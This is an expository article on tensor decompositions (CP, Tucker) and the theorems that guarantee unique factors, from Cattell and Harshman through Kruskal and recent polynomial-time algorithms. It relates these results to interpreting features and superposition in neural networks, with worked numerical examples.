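# Tensor rank and decomposition: what uniqueness results guarantee about the factors inside neural networks

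## Why matrix factors are ambiguous and what a third mode adds

A tensor is an array of numbers with several indices. A list has one index and a matrix has two, and most writers reserve "tensor" for arrays with three or more, such as a table of ratings by user, film and month. A tensor decomposition rewrites such an array as a combination of much simpler ones. Psychologists developed the two main methods in the 1960s and in 1970. Chemists took them up in the 1980s, and people in signal processing, neuroscience and machine learning have used them since.

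Under fairly mild conditions, a tensor splits into its simplest pieces in only one way, whereas a matrix almost always splits in infinitely many. *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks* (Borsoi, Usevich and Clausel, 2025) argues that this uniqueness allows the pieces to be interpreted directly. This matters to researchers who try to take trained neural networks apart, because they are looking for pieces they can interpret.

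### The numbers inside a network

A neural network passes a vector of numbers through a series of layers. A standard layer multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix, adds a constant vector and applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry. The entries of the matrices and constant vectors are the network's *weights*. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The vectors that the layers output for a given input are the *activations*, and each entry of an activation vector belongs to one *neuron*.

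Most large language models are transformers. A transformer keeps one long vector for each token (a word or piece of a word), and every layer computes something from that vector and adds the result back to it. This running total is called the *residual stream*. Two kinds of unit add to it. An *attention head* carries information to the current token from the vectors of other tokens, usually earlier ones. An *MLP* (multilayer perceptron) works on one token at a time. It maps the token's vector to a wide row of neurons, applies the nonlinear function, and maps the result back.

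*An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (Taylor, 2024) describes mechanistic interpretability as the attempt to reverse-engineer the algorithms a network has learned. Researchers usually analyze a network in terms of *features*, which are properties of the input (such as the text being in French) that the network represents as directions in the space of activations. Many researchers think networks hold more features than they have dimensions, so the directions have to overlap, which is called *superposition*. The standard tool for finding such features is the *sparse autoencoder*, a small second network that learns to rebuild activations from a long list of candidate directions, using only a few for each input.

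### One matrix, many factorisations

Suppose an analyst runs a set of inputs through a network, records the activations of some neurons, and stacks them in a matrix X with one row per input and one column per neuron. The analyst hopes to explain X with R features. In symbols,

X = ZD

where row r of D holds the direction of feature r, and the entry of Z in row i and column r is the amount of feature r in input i. A sparse autoencoder looks for an approximate factorisation of this form, with most of Z equal to zero. Principal component analysis looks for another.

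Now take any invertible R × R matrix M. Since MM⁻¹ is the identity matrix,

(ZM)(M⁻¹D) = ZD = X

so ZM and M⁻¹D fit the activations exactly as well as Z and D do. A case with two inputs, two neurons and two features shows how much this can matter. Let M have rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). Then:

```
   X            Z       D             ZM      M⁻¹D
[ 2  2 ]     [ 2 0 ] [ 1 1 ]       [ 2 2 ] [ 1 -1 ]
[ 1  3 ]  =  [ 1 1 ] [ 0 2 ]   =   [ 1 2 ] [ 0  2 ]
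```

On the first account, feature 1 raises both neurons together, and the first input contains only feature 1. On the second account, feature 1 raises one neuron and lowers the other, and the first input contains both features in equal amounts. The two accounts give different predictions for what happens when feature 1 is deleted from the first input. The remaining activations are (0, 0) on the first account and (0, 4) on the second.

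Collecting more inputs doesn't remove the ambiguity, because each new row of X adds a new row of Z, and M acts on that row too. *Tensor Decomposition for Signal Processing and Machine Learning* (Sidiropoulos, De Lathauwer and colleagues, 2016) gives the general result: low-rank factors of a matrix are never essentially unique unless the rank is one or the analyst imposes further constraints. "Essentially unique" means unique apart from the order of the pieces and the scaling of the vectors inside each piece. Superposition makes the problem worse. When there are more features than neurons, the rows of D are linearly dependent, so even an analyst who knew D could not work out Z from X without an extra assumption.

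The singular value decomposition (SVD), the best-known way to factor a matrix, gives a single answer when the singular values are all distinct, but only because it requires the directions to be orthogonal, as Kolda and Bader point out in *Tensor Decompositions and Applications*. In the example, neither version of D has perpendicular rows, so the SVD would return a third pair of directions that matches neither. Harshman and Lundy (1994), in *PARAFAC*, call restrictions like this one mathematically convenient and, at best, arbitrary. The problem is worse for a network in superposition, which has more feature directions than dimensions. Those directions cannot all be perpendicular, so the constraint rules out the true ones.

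Sparsity is a more plausible constraint, and it favours the first account over the second because Z contains a zero and ZM does not. However, a third account, in which Z is the identity matrix and D is X itself, is sparser than both. It makes each input its own feature, which is trivial with two inputs and impossible with thousands of inputs and far fewer features. The example still shows that the constraint selects the sparsest description, which is the right one if the network's features are sparse.

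### The rotation problem

Psychologists used the same equation decades before anyone applied it to neurons. In factor analysis, they tried to explain many people's scores on many tests with a few underlying factors. The rows of X were people and the columns were tests. Factor analysts called the choice of M "rotation", and the lack of a firm basis for choosing it "the rotation problem".

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone denied that this ambiguity was a problem. In a text reproduced in Classics in the History of Psychology, he compared the choice of factors to a physicist's choice between drawing a motion as one arrow and drawing it as several arrows along the x, y and z axes. Both are acceptable, and the choice is a matter of convenience. He later called the search for a unique solution an "illusory hunt for absolutes".

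Harshman (1970), in *Foundations of the PARAFAC procedure*, replied that this is true of descriptions but not of explanations. His example was the structure of intelligence. One school derived a single general ability plus many separate skills from a table of test correlations, while another derived a set of correlated basic abilities from the same table. Both accounts fit the table equally well, but they predict different patterns of damage from drugs and brain injuries, so Harshman considered them different theories. The two accounts of the small matrix above are also different theories in this sense, because they predict different results when someone deletes a feature.

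The most popular remedy at the time was Thurstone's "simple structure", which meant rotating the factors until each test depended strongly on as few of them as possible. Its defenders pointed out that the same factors kept turning up in study after study. Harshman replied that a consistent method will distort a consistent reality in a consistent way. If the true factors do not have simple structure, the rotation will return the same wrong set every time. Sparse autoencoders rely on a closely related criterion (few features per input, where Thurstone wanted few factors per test), and the objection seems to apply to them too. If two autoencoders trained on different texts agree, their agreement shows that the method is stable but not that the network's own features are sparse.

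Cattell (1944) proposed a different kind of remedy in *“Parallel Proportional Profiles” and other Principles for Determining the Choice of Factors*, which reviewed seven ways to settle the rotation and argued that one was the most fundamental. It requires two data sets that involve the same factors, collected under conditions that make some factors matter more in the second set than in the first. Cattell reasoned that if a factor is real, every number in its profile of influence should be multiplied by the same amount between the two sets. There is no reason to expect this of a factor that is only a by-product of the arithmetic. The analyst therefore looks for the one rotation at which each factor's profile in the second set is a scaled copy of its profile in the first.

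### A second matrix

The small example can test the idea. Suppose the analyst records the same two inputs again under a new condition, perhaps with a different instruction in front of each. In this condition feature 1 comes out three times as strong in both inputs, while feature 2 doesn't change. The new matrix is Z, times a diagonal matrix with 3 and 1 on its diagonal, times D:

```
first condition     second condition
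   [ 2  2 ]             [ 6  6 ]
   [ 1  3 ]             [ 3  5 ]
```

The rival factors ZM and M⁻¹D fit the first matrix exactly, but they can't also fit the second, whatever new strengths p and q we give them. Matching the first row of the second matrix requires p = 3 and q = 3, and those values make the second row (3, 9) instead of (3, 5).

The algebra shows why. To reproduce the second matrix, the rival factors need M⁻¹ diag(3, 1) M between them, and for this M that product has rows (3, 2) and (0, 1). The 2 off the diagonal mixes the features, and a mere change of strength cannot produce it. For two unequal strengths, the product is diagonal only when M does nothing beyond reordering and rescaling the features, and those are harmless. Had both features tripled, though, the middle matrix would have been three times the identity, M would have cancelled out, and the whole ambiguity would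 have come back. Cattell saw this too. He dismissed agreement between two samples taken under the same conditions as "an empty challenge", since matrices that differ only by sampling error add nothing that could fix the rotation. The features have to change by different amounts. (The exact conditions are the subject of "When a CP decomposition is unique".)

### Components, rank and flattening

The two matrices together form a tensor of size 2 × 2 × 2. Its *order* is three because it has three indices. Each index is called a *mode*, and here the modes are inputs, neurons and conditions. Each of the two matrices is a *slice* of the tensor.

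The *outer product* of two vectors is the matrix of all products of their entries. For (2, 1) and (1, 1) it has rows (2, 2) and (1, 1). With a third vector, say (1, 3), the outer product becomes a tensor: the first slice is that matrix times 1 and the second is that matrix times 3. A tensor that is a single non-zero outer product of one vector per mode has rank one, and such a tensor is a *component* when it serves as a term in a sum. The example is the sum of two:

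```
              first slice   second slice
component 1     [ 2 2 ]       [ 6 6 ]      (2,1) ∘ (1,1) ∘ (1,3)
                [ 1 1 ]       [ 3 3 ]

component 2     [ 0 0 ]       [ 0 0 ]      (0,1) ∘ (0,2) ∘ (1,1)
                [ 0 2 ]       [ 0 2 ]
```

The vectors on the right are *factor vectors*. Collecting the ones that belong to a single mode as columns gives that mode's *factor matrix*, and analysts usually call the three factor matrices A, B and C. Here A is Z, B is D transposed, and C has rows (1, 1) and (3, 1). Writing a tensor as a sum of components is a *CP decomposition*. Entry by entry,

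x_ijk = Σ_r a_ir b_jr c_kr

and the smallest number of components that gives the tensor exactly is its *CP rank*. The example has CP rank 2.

For matrices, this definition gives ordinary rank, which can't exceed the number of rows or columns, but the CP rank of a higher-order tensor can exceed the size of every mode. Sidiropoulos and colleagues give the example of multiplying complex numbers. The product of x₁ + ix₂ and y₁ + iy₂ has real part x₁y₁ − x₂y₂ and imaginary part x₁y₂ + x₂y₁, and the coefficients form a 2 × 2 × 2 tensor. Its first slice has rows (1, 0) and (0, −1), and its second has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). Over the real numbers, this tensor has CP rank 3, which means that three multiplications (x₁y₁, x₂y₂ and (x₁ + x₂)(y₁ + y₂)) are enough to find the product, whereas the schoolbook method uses four. CP decomposition is attractive for studying superposition because it can have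 more components than dimensions.

*Flattening* a tensor, which some authors call unfolding or matricization, means laying its entries out as a matrix. Flattening the example along its first mode puts the slices side by side and gives rows (2, 2, 6, 6) and (1, 3, 3, 5). Flattening along the third mode turns each slice into one long row, read down the columns:

```
[ 2 1 2 3 ]     [ 1 1 ] [ 2 1 2 1 ]
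[ 6 3 6 5 ]  =  [ 3 1 ] [ 0 0 0 2 ]
```

This is an ordinary matrix factorisation, except that each row of the right-hand matrix must be an outer product of two vectors when folded back into a 2 × 2 square. Mixing the rows breaks this constraint. For example, their sum is (2, 1, 2, 3), which folds into the first slice of the tensor, and that slice has rank two. A tensor's uniqueness therefore comes from requiring every piece to be rank one in all the modes at once. An analyst who flattens the array and ignores how it folds back loses this constraint, and the ambiguity of matrix factors returns.

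A *Tucker decomposition* is looser. It multiplies a *core tensor*, usually a small one, by one matrix in each mode:

x_ijk = Σ_p Σ_q Σ_r g_pqr a_ip b_jq c_kr

The number g_pqr gives the strength of the interaction between column p of A, column q of B and column r of C. A CP decomposition is the special case in which the core is zero except where p = q = r. The rival factors ZM and M⁻¹D, which failed as a CP decomposition, give an exact Tucker decomposition if the third mode is unchanged and the core has the identity as its first slice and rows (3, 2) and (0, 1) in its second. The off-diagonal 2, which a CP decomposition could not accommodate, is now an interaction in the core. In an example this small, the core is as big as the tensor, so the decomposition saves no space. The extra freedom in the core also leaves the choice of M open again.

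### PARAFAC and CANDECOMP

Kolda and Bader trace the idea of writing a tensor as a sum of rank-one terms to Hitchcock in 1927, before Cattell's paper, and report that it drew little attention for decades. Ledyard Tucker published his decomposition in papers from 1963 to 1966. According to Harshman and Lundy, he also coined the word "mode", for "mode of measurement".

Cattell's work on his own method had stalled. He had a procedure only for uncorrelated factors, and a trial with rats, in which one group varied more in hunger and the other in thirst, gave a result he found questionable. Harshman (2005), in *The Parafac Model and its Variants*, explained part of the problem. Cattell worked with correlations, and computing a correlation rescales every variable to the same variance in each dataset, which removes the proportional changes that the method depends on. Covariances keep those changes,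 but the psychometrician William Meredith showed in the late 1960s that even two covariance matrices do not determine the rotation if the angles between the factors can differ from one dataset to the other.

Harshman replaced the comparison of two factor analyses with a single analysis of the three-way table of raw scores, a change he described as "relatively modest". Each factor's contribution to a score had been the person's weight times the test's weight, and he multiplied this by a weight for the occasion. He called the method PARAFAC, for parallel factors, and tried it first on synthetic data with known factors, then on recordings of 11 people saying 8 vowels. The measurements were the pitch and first three resonant frequencies of each vowel. PARAFAC extracted three factors from these measurements, and they agreed with existing theory about vowel quality.

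J. Douglas Carroll and Jih-Jie Chang reached the same equation in the same year while studying judgments of similarity. Researchers use these judgments to place tones or countries in a space so that the ones people find alike lie close together. Averaging the judgments over people removed the differences between their points of view. Carroll and Chang took up a model from earlier work by Horan in which everybody shares the same space, but each person stretches or shrinks its axes. A simple set of weights then describes how individuals differ, as the Psychometric Society notes in an appreciation of their paper. They named their general decomposition CANDECOMP, for canonical decomposition. The label CP, for CANDECOMP/PARAFAC, dates from 2000.

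### Change in strength, not in direction

Behind both versions lies one assumption. For slice k of the tensor, the CP equation reads

X_k = A D_k Bᵀ

where D_k is a diagonal matrix that holds the strengths of the factors in that slice. A and B carry no index k. From one slice to the next a factor may grow, shrink or change sign, but its pattern over the inputs and its direction over the neurons have to stay the same.

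In 1970, Harshman used two examples to show when it is reasonable to assume that a factor's effects all change by the same proportion. In the first, researchers measure many businesses on production, wages and layoffs every month for five years. Inflationary pressure acts on the whole economy, so when it rises, its effect on each business should rise in proportion to that business's sensitivity. He called this system variation. In the second, the same people answer a personality questionnaire on several occasions. There may well be a hostility factor, but it exists in each person separately, and there is no reason one person's hostility should double in the same week as another's. This is object variation, and it violates the assumption. With only two modes, nobody can tell the cases apart because the equation is the same for both. In his 2005 lecture, Harshman also distinguished factors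 that change in length from factors that change in orientation. Changes in orientation need a Tucker model.

The assumption is strong when applied to a network. Suppose the third mode is token position. If the feature "this text is in French" is twice as active at position 20 as at position 10 in one French text, it has to be twice as active there in every French text in the set, and its direction has to be the same at both positions. Some features may come close to this, but others surely won't, as "Tensors that the analyst builds from activations and interactions" shows.

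Harshman and Lundy argued that when factors meet this strict demand by changing in proportion, and separate halves of the data yield the same factors, it is hard to see what could produce the pattern except a common influence on the variables. They allowed that someone might find another explanation. They also insisted on the split-half test, because an algorithm will return a set of axes whether or not the data contain enough variation to determine them.

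Researchers who followed Cattell were rarely in doubt about the three modes, because their data already came divided into people, tests and occasions. The choice is less clear for a neural network. Suppose an analyst records the activations in every layer of a 12-layer model, for 500 prompts at 10 token positions. The analyst could form an array of prompts by neurons by positions for one layer, or of prompts by neurons by layers for one position, or could flatten prompts and positions into a single mode, which leaves a matrix for each layer. Each of the three-way arrays may have a unique CP decomposition, but the components of one are not guaranteed to match those of another.

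When a tensor stacks the weights of several MLP layers, it matches neurons by index, even though neuron 5 of one layer has no particular relation to neuron 5 of the next. Reordering the neurons within a layer and adjusting the weights to match leaves the network's function unchanged, but it changes the tensor and, in general, its components. A theorem about that tensor is still true, but the components it describes partly reflect how the neurons were numbered.

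In certain networks with multiplicative layers, the weights themselves form a tensor, so the analyst has much less to decide. In other networks, the analyst chooses how to arrange the network's numbers into a tensor. Whether a decomposition is unique may therefore depend partly on that choice, as well as on the network itself.

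## When a CP decomposition is unique

Once the modes are fixed, the number of CP decompositions a tensor has depends on its factor vectors. Each condition in this section tests whether the factor vectors of different components differ enough for the decomposition to be unique. The oldest condition comes with a method for finding the components, usually named after the statistician Robert Jennrich.

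### Jennrich's algorithm

Take a tensor with two slices and r components. Suppose that the r columns of A are linearly independent, that the same holds for B, and that both matrices are square. Then

T₁ = A diag(c₁) Bᵀ

T₂ = A diag(c₂) Bᵀ

where c₁ and c₂ are the two rows of C, which hold the strengths of the components in each slice. The analyst has T₁ and T₂ but none of the matrices on the right. If no strength in c₁ is zero, T₁ has an inverse, and multiplying T₂ by that inverse makes B cancel:

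T₂T₁⁻¹ = A diag(c₂) Bᵀ (Bᵀ)⁻¹ diag(c₁)⁻¹ A⁻¹ = A diag(c₂/c₁) A⁻¹

An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only scales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. The equation above means that the columns of A are eigenvectors of T₂T₁⁻¹. Each column's eigenvalue is the ratio of that component's strength in the second slice to its strength in the first. Any linear algebra package can compute these eigenvectors and eigenvalues.

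Here is a small case:

```
   T₁           T₂          T₂T₁⁻¹
[ 1  1 ]     [ 1  2 ]     [ 1  1 ]
[ 0  1 ]     [ 0  2 ]     [ 0  2 ]
```

The matrix on the right has eigenvalues 1 and 2, with eigenvectors (1, 0) and (1, 1). These are the columns of A. If we set both strengths in the first slice to 1, then Bᵀ = A⁻¹T₁, which is the identity matrix. The two components are therefore

```
(1,0) ∘ (1,0) ∘ (1,1)      same strength in both slices
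(1,1) ∘ (0,1) ∘ (1,2)      twice as strong in the second slice
```

The calculation also proves that these components are the only ones. T₂T₁⁻¹ depends only on the entries of the tensor, so the first-mode vectors of any other pair of components would have to be eigenvectors of the same matrix. A 2 × 2 matrix with two different eigenvalues has only one eigenvector direction for each eigenvalue.

If the second slice had been 3T₁, then T₂T₁⁻¹ would be three times the identity and every vector would be an eigenvector. The rotation ambiguity would then return, as it does whenever all the features change by the same factor. It can also affect only some components. If three components have ratios 1, 1 and 2, the first two can mix freely with each other, but the third is still unique.

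Applying the same steps to the two recordings in the previous section gives eigenvalues 3 and 1 and returns the columns of Z. The tensor for multiplying complex numbers gives eigenvalues i and −i, so it has no decomposition into two real components. This is consistent with its CP rank of 3 over the real numbers.

*Polynomial-time Tensor Decomposition under the Kruskal Condition and the Lovitz-Petrov Generalization* (Sivan, 2026) describes the version for any number of slices, which replaces T₁ and T₂ with two random weighted sums of all the slices. It works whenever A and B have independent columns and no two columns of C are proportional, because random weights then give every component a different ratio. If a mode has more than r dimensions, the analyst first compresses it to r dimensions that contain the columns of its factor matrix.

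Jennrich's algorithm requires the components' vectors to be linearly independent in two of the modes, so it can't find more components than either of those modes has dimensions. It therefore can't recover the overlapping features of a network in superposition, which outnumber the dimensions.

### Kruskal's theorem

Joseph Kruskal removed this restriction in 1977. According to Rhodes, who later found a much shorter proof, Kruskal's motivation was a latent-class model, in which people's answers to several questions depend on which hidden group they belong to.

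The theorem uses the *k-rank*, or Kruskal rank, which is stricter than the ordinary rank of a matrix. The ordinary rank is the size of the largest linearly independent set of columns, while the k-rank is the largest k such that *every* set of k columns is linearly independent. A matrix with a hundred nonzero columns, two of them parallel, has k-rank 1 no matter how varied the others are.

Suppose that a tensor of order three is a sum of r components, and that its factor matrices have k-ranks k₁, k₂ and k₃. If

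k₁ + k₂ + k₃ ≥ 2r + 2

then the CP rank of the tensor is r and the decomposition is essentially unique. For a tensor of order m the condition is

k₁ + k₂ + … + k_m ≥ 2r + m − 1

*A generalization of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition* (Lovitz and Petrov, 2021) credits this extension to Sidiropoulos and Bro (2000). Jennrich's condition is the special case in which two factor matrices have k-rank r and the third has k-rank at least 2.

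Suppose a 4 × 4 × 4 tensor has 2 in the four entries where i = j = k and 1 everywhere else. It is the sum of five components. One has the vector (1, 1, 1, 1) in every mode and contributes 1 to every entry. The other four each have a single coordinate vector, such as (1, 0, 0, 0), in every mode, and add the extra 1 on the diagonal. Any four of these five vectors are linearly independent, so the k-rank is 4 in each mode. The three k-ranks sum to 12, exactly the minimum the theorem requires for five components (2 × 5 + 2), so no other five rank-one tensors add up to this tensor. With five components in four dimensions, this is a small case of superposition in which the overlap between vectors does not prevent a unique decomposition.

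Changing one vector is enough to make it fail. The table shows the result when the fifth component keeps (1, 1, 1, 1) in the first two modes but has a different vector in the third.

| Fifth vector in the third mode | k-ranks | Sum (12 needed) | Is the decomposition unique? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4, 4, 4 | 12 | Yes |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | 4, 4, 2 | 10 | Yes, although Kruskal's condition fails |
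| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 4, 4, 1 | 9 | No |

In the last row, the first and fifth components have the same vector in the third mode. Their sum is the outer product of a rank-two matrix and that vector, and a rank-two matrix can be written as a sum of two rank-one matrices in infinitely many ways.

In the middle row, (1, 1, 0, 0) is the sum of two of the coordinate vectors, so three of the five vectors are dependent and the k-rank falls to 2. The decomposition is still unique, for a reason given below, so Kruskal's condition is sufficient but not necessary. This is partly because the k-rank depends only on the smallest dependent set of columns, however independent the others are. *Kruskal's theorem* (2009), which gives a short geometric version of the proof, also notes that several inequalities in the argument are far from sharp and that Kruskal proved versions with weaker hypotheses.

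The bound cannot be lowered, though. Lovitz and Petrov cite Harm Derksen, who constructed tensors that miss the bound by one and have more than one decomposition. The proportional slices above are a simple example, with two components and k-ranks of 2, 2 and 1, which add up to 5 when the theorem requires 6. Taveira Blomenhofer and Lovitz (2026) show in *Border rank=rank for Kruskal tensors and a Kruskal's theorem for skew decompositions* that when the sum is one short, the CP rank is still r, so no shorter decomposition exists, but there may be others of the same length.

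### Finding the components

Kruskal proved that the decomposition is unique but gave no way to find it. Bhargava, Schulman and Sivan (2026), in *An Algorithmic Proof of Kruskal's Tensor Decomposition Theorem*, prove the theorem by constructing the components. They call their proof the first of its kind. Taveira Blomenhofer and Lovitz instead credit Domanov and De Lathauwer (2014) with the first, and describe the newer proof as similar but with a thorough analysis of the running time.

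The proof looks at weighted sums of the slices. With weights f = (f₁, f₂, …), the sum is

Σ_k f_k T_k = Σ_r (f · c_r) a_r b_rᵀ

where a_r, b_r and c_r are the factor vectors of component r. Component r drops out of the sum exactly when f is perpendicular to c_r. A weighted sum with unusually low rank is therefore a sign that many components have dropped out, and it gives information about the directions of their vectors.

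The sign could be false if the remaining components overlapped so much that their sum had low rank too. Kruskal's condition prevents this. If w components remain, the rank of the sum is at least

min(w, k₁) + min(w, k₂) − w

For the tensor with 2s on its diagonal, this lower bound is 2, 3, 4 and 3 when w is 2, 3, 4 and 5, respectively. At least two components always remain, because a non-zero f is perpendicular to at most three of the five vectors. The lowest possible rank is therefore 2, and a sum has that rank only when exactly three components have dropped out.

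A hand calculation confirms this. With weights f = (f₁, f₂, f₃, f₄), the weighted sum of that tensor's slices is a diagonal matrix with the entries of f on the diagonal, plus (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + f₄) times the matrix of ones. This sum has rank 2 for ten directions of f: four like (1, 0, 0, 0) and six like (1, −1, 0, 0).

The algorithm has four steps.

1. **Random projection.** Multiply one mode by a random matrix that reduces it to k dimensions, where k is at most the smallest k-rank. With probability one, every k of the projected vectors are independent. (In the example k is 4 and the mode already has four dimensions, so there is nothing to reduce.)
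2. **Slice combinations of minimal rank.** Find every weighted sum of slices with the lowest possible rank, which is r − k + 1. This means solving a system of polynomial equations, and it is the expensive part.
3. **Hyperplane reconstruction.** The directions perpendicular to a given c_r form a hyperplane, and the solutions from step 2 lie where these hyperplanes meet. In the example, every true hyperplane contains six of the ten directions and any other contains at most five. The six differences like (1, −1, 0, 0) all lie on the hyperplane perpendicular to (1, 1, 1, 1), for instance, whereas the one perpendicular to (1, 1, 0, 0) contains only four of the ten. Counting identifies the true hyperplanes, and their perpendiculars are the vectors c_r.
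4. **Reduction to Jennrich.** Choose weights that remove k − 2 of the components. The rest satisfy Jennrich's condition. In the example, the third and fourth slices contain nothing of the first two coordinate components, so Jennrich's algorithm can extract the other three. Subtracting them from the tensor leaves two components, which are easy to separate because their third-mode vectors are now known. A final set of linear equations recovers the original vectors of the projected mode.

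The algorithm uses randomness only to save time. Slower, deterministic steps could replace the random ones, and the output would then depend only on the tensor. Bhargava and colleagues also prove that all decompositions of minimal length have the same k-ranks, so a second minimal decomposition would also satisfy Kruskal's condition. The algorithm would then have to return both, but it returns only one, so the decomposition is unique.

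For a tensor with sides n₁, n₂ and n₃, the algorithm runs in time (n₁ + n₂ + n₃)^O(k), where k is 2r + 2 minus the largest sum of two k-ranks. The running time is exponential only in k, which never exceeds the smallest k-rank. When the k-ranks are r, r − 1 and 3, barely outside Jennrich's case, k is 3 and the algorithm is fast. Bhargava and colleagues knew of no earlier method with a sub-exponential time bound even for this case. When all three k-ranks are about two thirds of r, so is k, and the algorithm is far too slow for hundreds of components. This balanced case is the one to expect when the three modes have equal size and r, the number of components, exceeds that size.

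### A weaker condition that is easier to check

The algorithm assumes that Kruskal's condition holds. Computing the k-rank of a matrix and checking Kruskal's condition are both NP-hard, so neither can be done in polynomial time on every input unless P = NP. An analyst might therefore compute a decomposition that reproduces the tensor exactly but have no efficient way to use Kruskal's theorem to show that it is unique.

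Lovitz and Petrov's generalisation turned out to be the way around this. It replaces the k-ranks with ordinary ranks, but applies them to every group of components. For a group S of two or more components, let A_S, B_S and C_S be the factor matrices with only the columns in S. If

rank A_S + rank B_S + rank C_S ≥ 2|S| + 2

for every such group, then the decomposition is unique. (For order m, the right-hand side is 2|S| + m − 1.) Every decomposition that satisfies Kruskal's condition satisfies this one.

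The middle row of the table shows the difference. The group most at risk of failing the condition contains the three components whose third-mode vectors are dependent. Its ranks are 3, 3 and 2, which add up to 8, and the condition requires 2 × 3 + 2 = 8. The other groups pass as well, so the decomposition is unique. In the last row, the decomposition is not unique, and the condition correctly fails. The two components that share a vector have ranks 2, 2 and 1, which add up to 5, below the required 6.

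The proof is quite different from Kruskal's. If a tensor has two decompositions, the second no longer than the first, subtracting one from the other gives a list of rank-one tensors that add up to zero. Lovitz and Petrov's "splitting theorem" shows that when the factor vectors in such a list span enough dimensions for its length, the list divides into two parts whose spans have only zero in common, so each part adds up to zero separately. The condition on groups allows the division to continue until only pairs are left, each consisting of a component from the first decomposition and the same component from the second.

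Sivan noticed that Lovitz and Petrov's condition can be checked without going through all the groups, of which there are about 10³⁰¹ for a thousand components. The left-hand side minus 2|S| is a *submodular* function of the group, which means that adding a component to a larger group never raises the value by more than adding it to a smaller group inside it. Standard algorithms find the minimum of such functions in polynomial time. This makes the condition easier to check than Kruskal's, even though it is more general. Lovitz and Petrov had thought that checking it would take about as much computation as checking Kruskal's, since both seem to require going through all the groups.

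Sivan also gives a randomised algorithm that finds the components in polynomial time whenever the condition holds, and therefore whenever Kruskal's does. This settles a question that Bhaskara, Charikar, Moitra and Vijayaraghavan posed in 2014 with a $100 prize. Taveira Blomenhofer and Lovitz had shown that computing the dimension of the set of low-rank sums of slices is NP-hard. Searching for these sums reveals that dimension, so speeding up the search could not have given a polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP.

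Sivan's method avoids the search by using eigenvectors again. For a tensor of order three, it draws random weights for all three modes and forms the weighted sum of slices along each mode, which gives three matrices. It arranges these as blocks of one large square matrix with n₁ + n₂ + n₃ rows, with signs chosen so that the matrix equals minus its own transpose. Each component adds exactly 2 to the rank of this matrix. For the tensor with 2s on its diagonal, the matrix is 12 × 12 and has rank 10.

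The algorithm builds another matrix of the same kind, with weights taken from the original matrix's null space. It then multiplies the new matrix by the inverse of the original, on the subspace where the original is invertible, much as Jennrich's algorithm multiplies T₂ by T₁⁻¹. In the example, the product has five distinct eigenvalues, each appearing twice, and each eigenvalue isolates one component.

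This construction gives one explanation for the 2 in 2r + 2. The original matrix sends the vector of original weights to zero, but using that vector again would only produce the same matrix. The algorithm needs at least one more vector that the original matrix sends to zero, so the modes need at least 2r + 2 dimensions between them.

An analyst with an exact tensor can now, in polynomial time, compute a decomposition and certify that it is the only one of minimal length. Sivan proves this for exact arithmetic on real numbers. Measured data contain errors, which are covered in the section "How many components can be recovered, at what cost and under how much noise".

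### Merging modes

Flattening a tensor into a matrix loses uniqueness, but merging some of its modes can help establish it as long as at least three remain. Merging two modes replaces each component's two factor vectors with their outer product, written as a single vector. These vectors lie in a higher-dimensional space, so more of them can be linearly independent. If the old k-ranks are k₁ and k₂, the new one is at least k₁ + k₂ − 1, or r if that is smaller.

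A tensor of order five with three entries along each side, made of nine components with randomly chosen vectors, fails Kruskal's condition. No k-rank can exceed 3, so the k-ranks add up to at most 15, and the condition for order five requires 2 × 9 + 4 = 22. Merging the first mode with the second and the third with the fourth gives a 9 × 9 × 3 tensor with k-ranks 9, 9 and 3. These add up to 21, and the condition for order three requires only 20, so the decomposition is unique. Jennrich's algorithm will find the components. Each vector of length nine then folds back into a rank-one 3 × 3 matrix, which gives the two original vectors.

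If the merged tensor has a unique decomposition, so does the original, because any other set of nine components for the original would also give another set for the merged tensor. Bhargava and colleagues show that if a tensor of higher order satisfies Kruskal's condition, some way of merging its modes gives a tensor of order three that satisfies it too, so three modes are always enough to apply the condition. Lovitz and Petrov's condition has a more flexible merged version, which lets the analyst merge the modes differently for each group of components.

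### One tensor and almost every tensor

The theorems so far apply to a particular tensor, so an analyst who has a decomposition can check the condition on its factor vectors. Much of the literature instead proves generic identifiability. A tensor size and a number of components r are *generically identifiable* if the decomposition is essentially unique for all choices of factor vectors except a set of measure zero. Borsoi and colleagues use this definition. It implies that if the factor vectors are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the decomposition is unique with probability one.

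For any tensor size and number of components where Kruskal's condition can hold, it implies generic identifiability. A set of r random vectors in n dimensions has k-rank min(n, r), so nearly every 4 × 4 × 4 tensor with five components satisfies the condition, as the one in the first row of the table does. The tensor in the last row has the same size and number of components, but it is one of the exceptions, and its decomposition isn't unique.

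Generic results are attractive because they cover far more components than Kruskal's theorem. But they can't show that a given tensor is outside the exceptional set, and the weights of a trained network are not a random draw. The exceptions are often the kind of regularity that training might produce, such as two components with the same vector in one mode. Without further checking, a generic theorem about a trained network is good reason to expect uniqueness, but it isn't a proof. ("Recovering a network's weights from its function" returns to this in the case where the unknowns are the weights themselves.)

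Taveira Blomenhofer and Lovitz add that the tensors satisfying Kruskal's condition form an open set among the tensors of CP rank r. A small enough change to such a tensor therefore preserves the condition if the rank stays at r. However, an arbitrary small change, such as rounding error, will usually change the rank.

### What the guarantee covers

If a tensor is exactly the sum of r rank-one components that satisfy one of these conditions, no other set of r or fewer rank-one tensors adds up to it. The components are unique as whole arrays, but their factor vectors are unique only up to scale. Reversing the signs of two vectors in the same component leaves the component unchanged, so the decomposition does not determine which of two opposite directions in the space of neurons is the "positive" one.

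Uniqueness holds only among decompositions with at most r components, because any component can be split in two. For example, (1, 1) ∘ (0, 1) ∘ (1, 2) is the sum of (1, 1) ∘ (0, 1) ∘ (1, 0) and (1, 1) ∘ (0, 1) ∘ (0, 2), and the last vector can be divided in infinitely many other ways. An analyst who looks for six components in a tensor that has five can therefore find infinitely many exact decompositions. The uniqueness theorems help rule out too large an r only after someone has found a decomposition that satisfies their conditions, which proves that its number of components is the right value.

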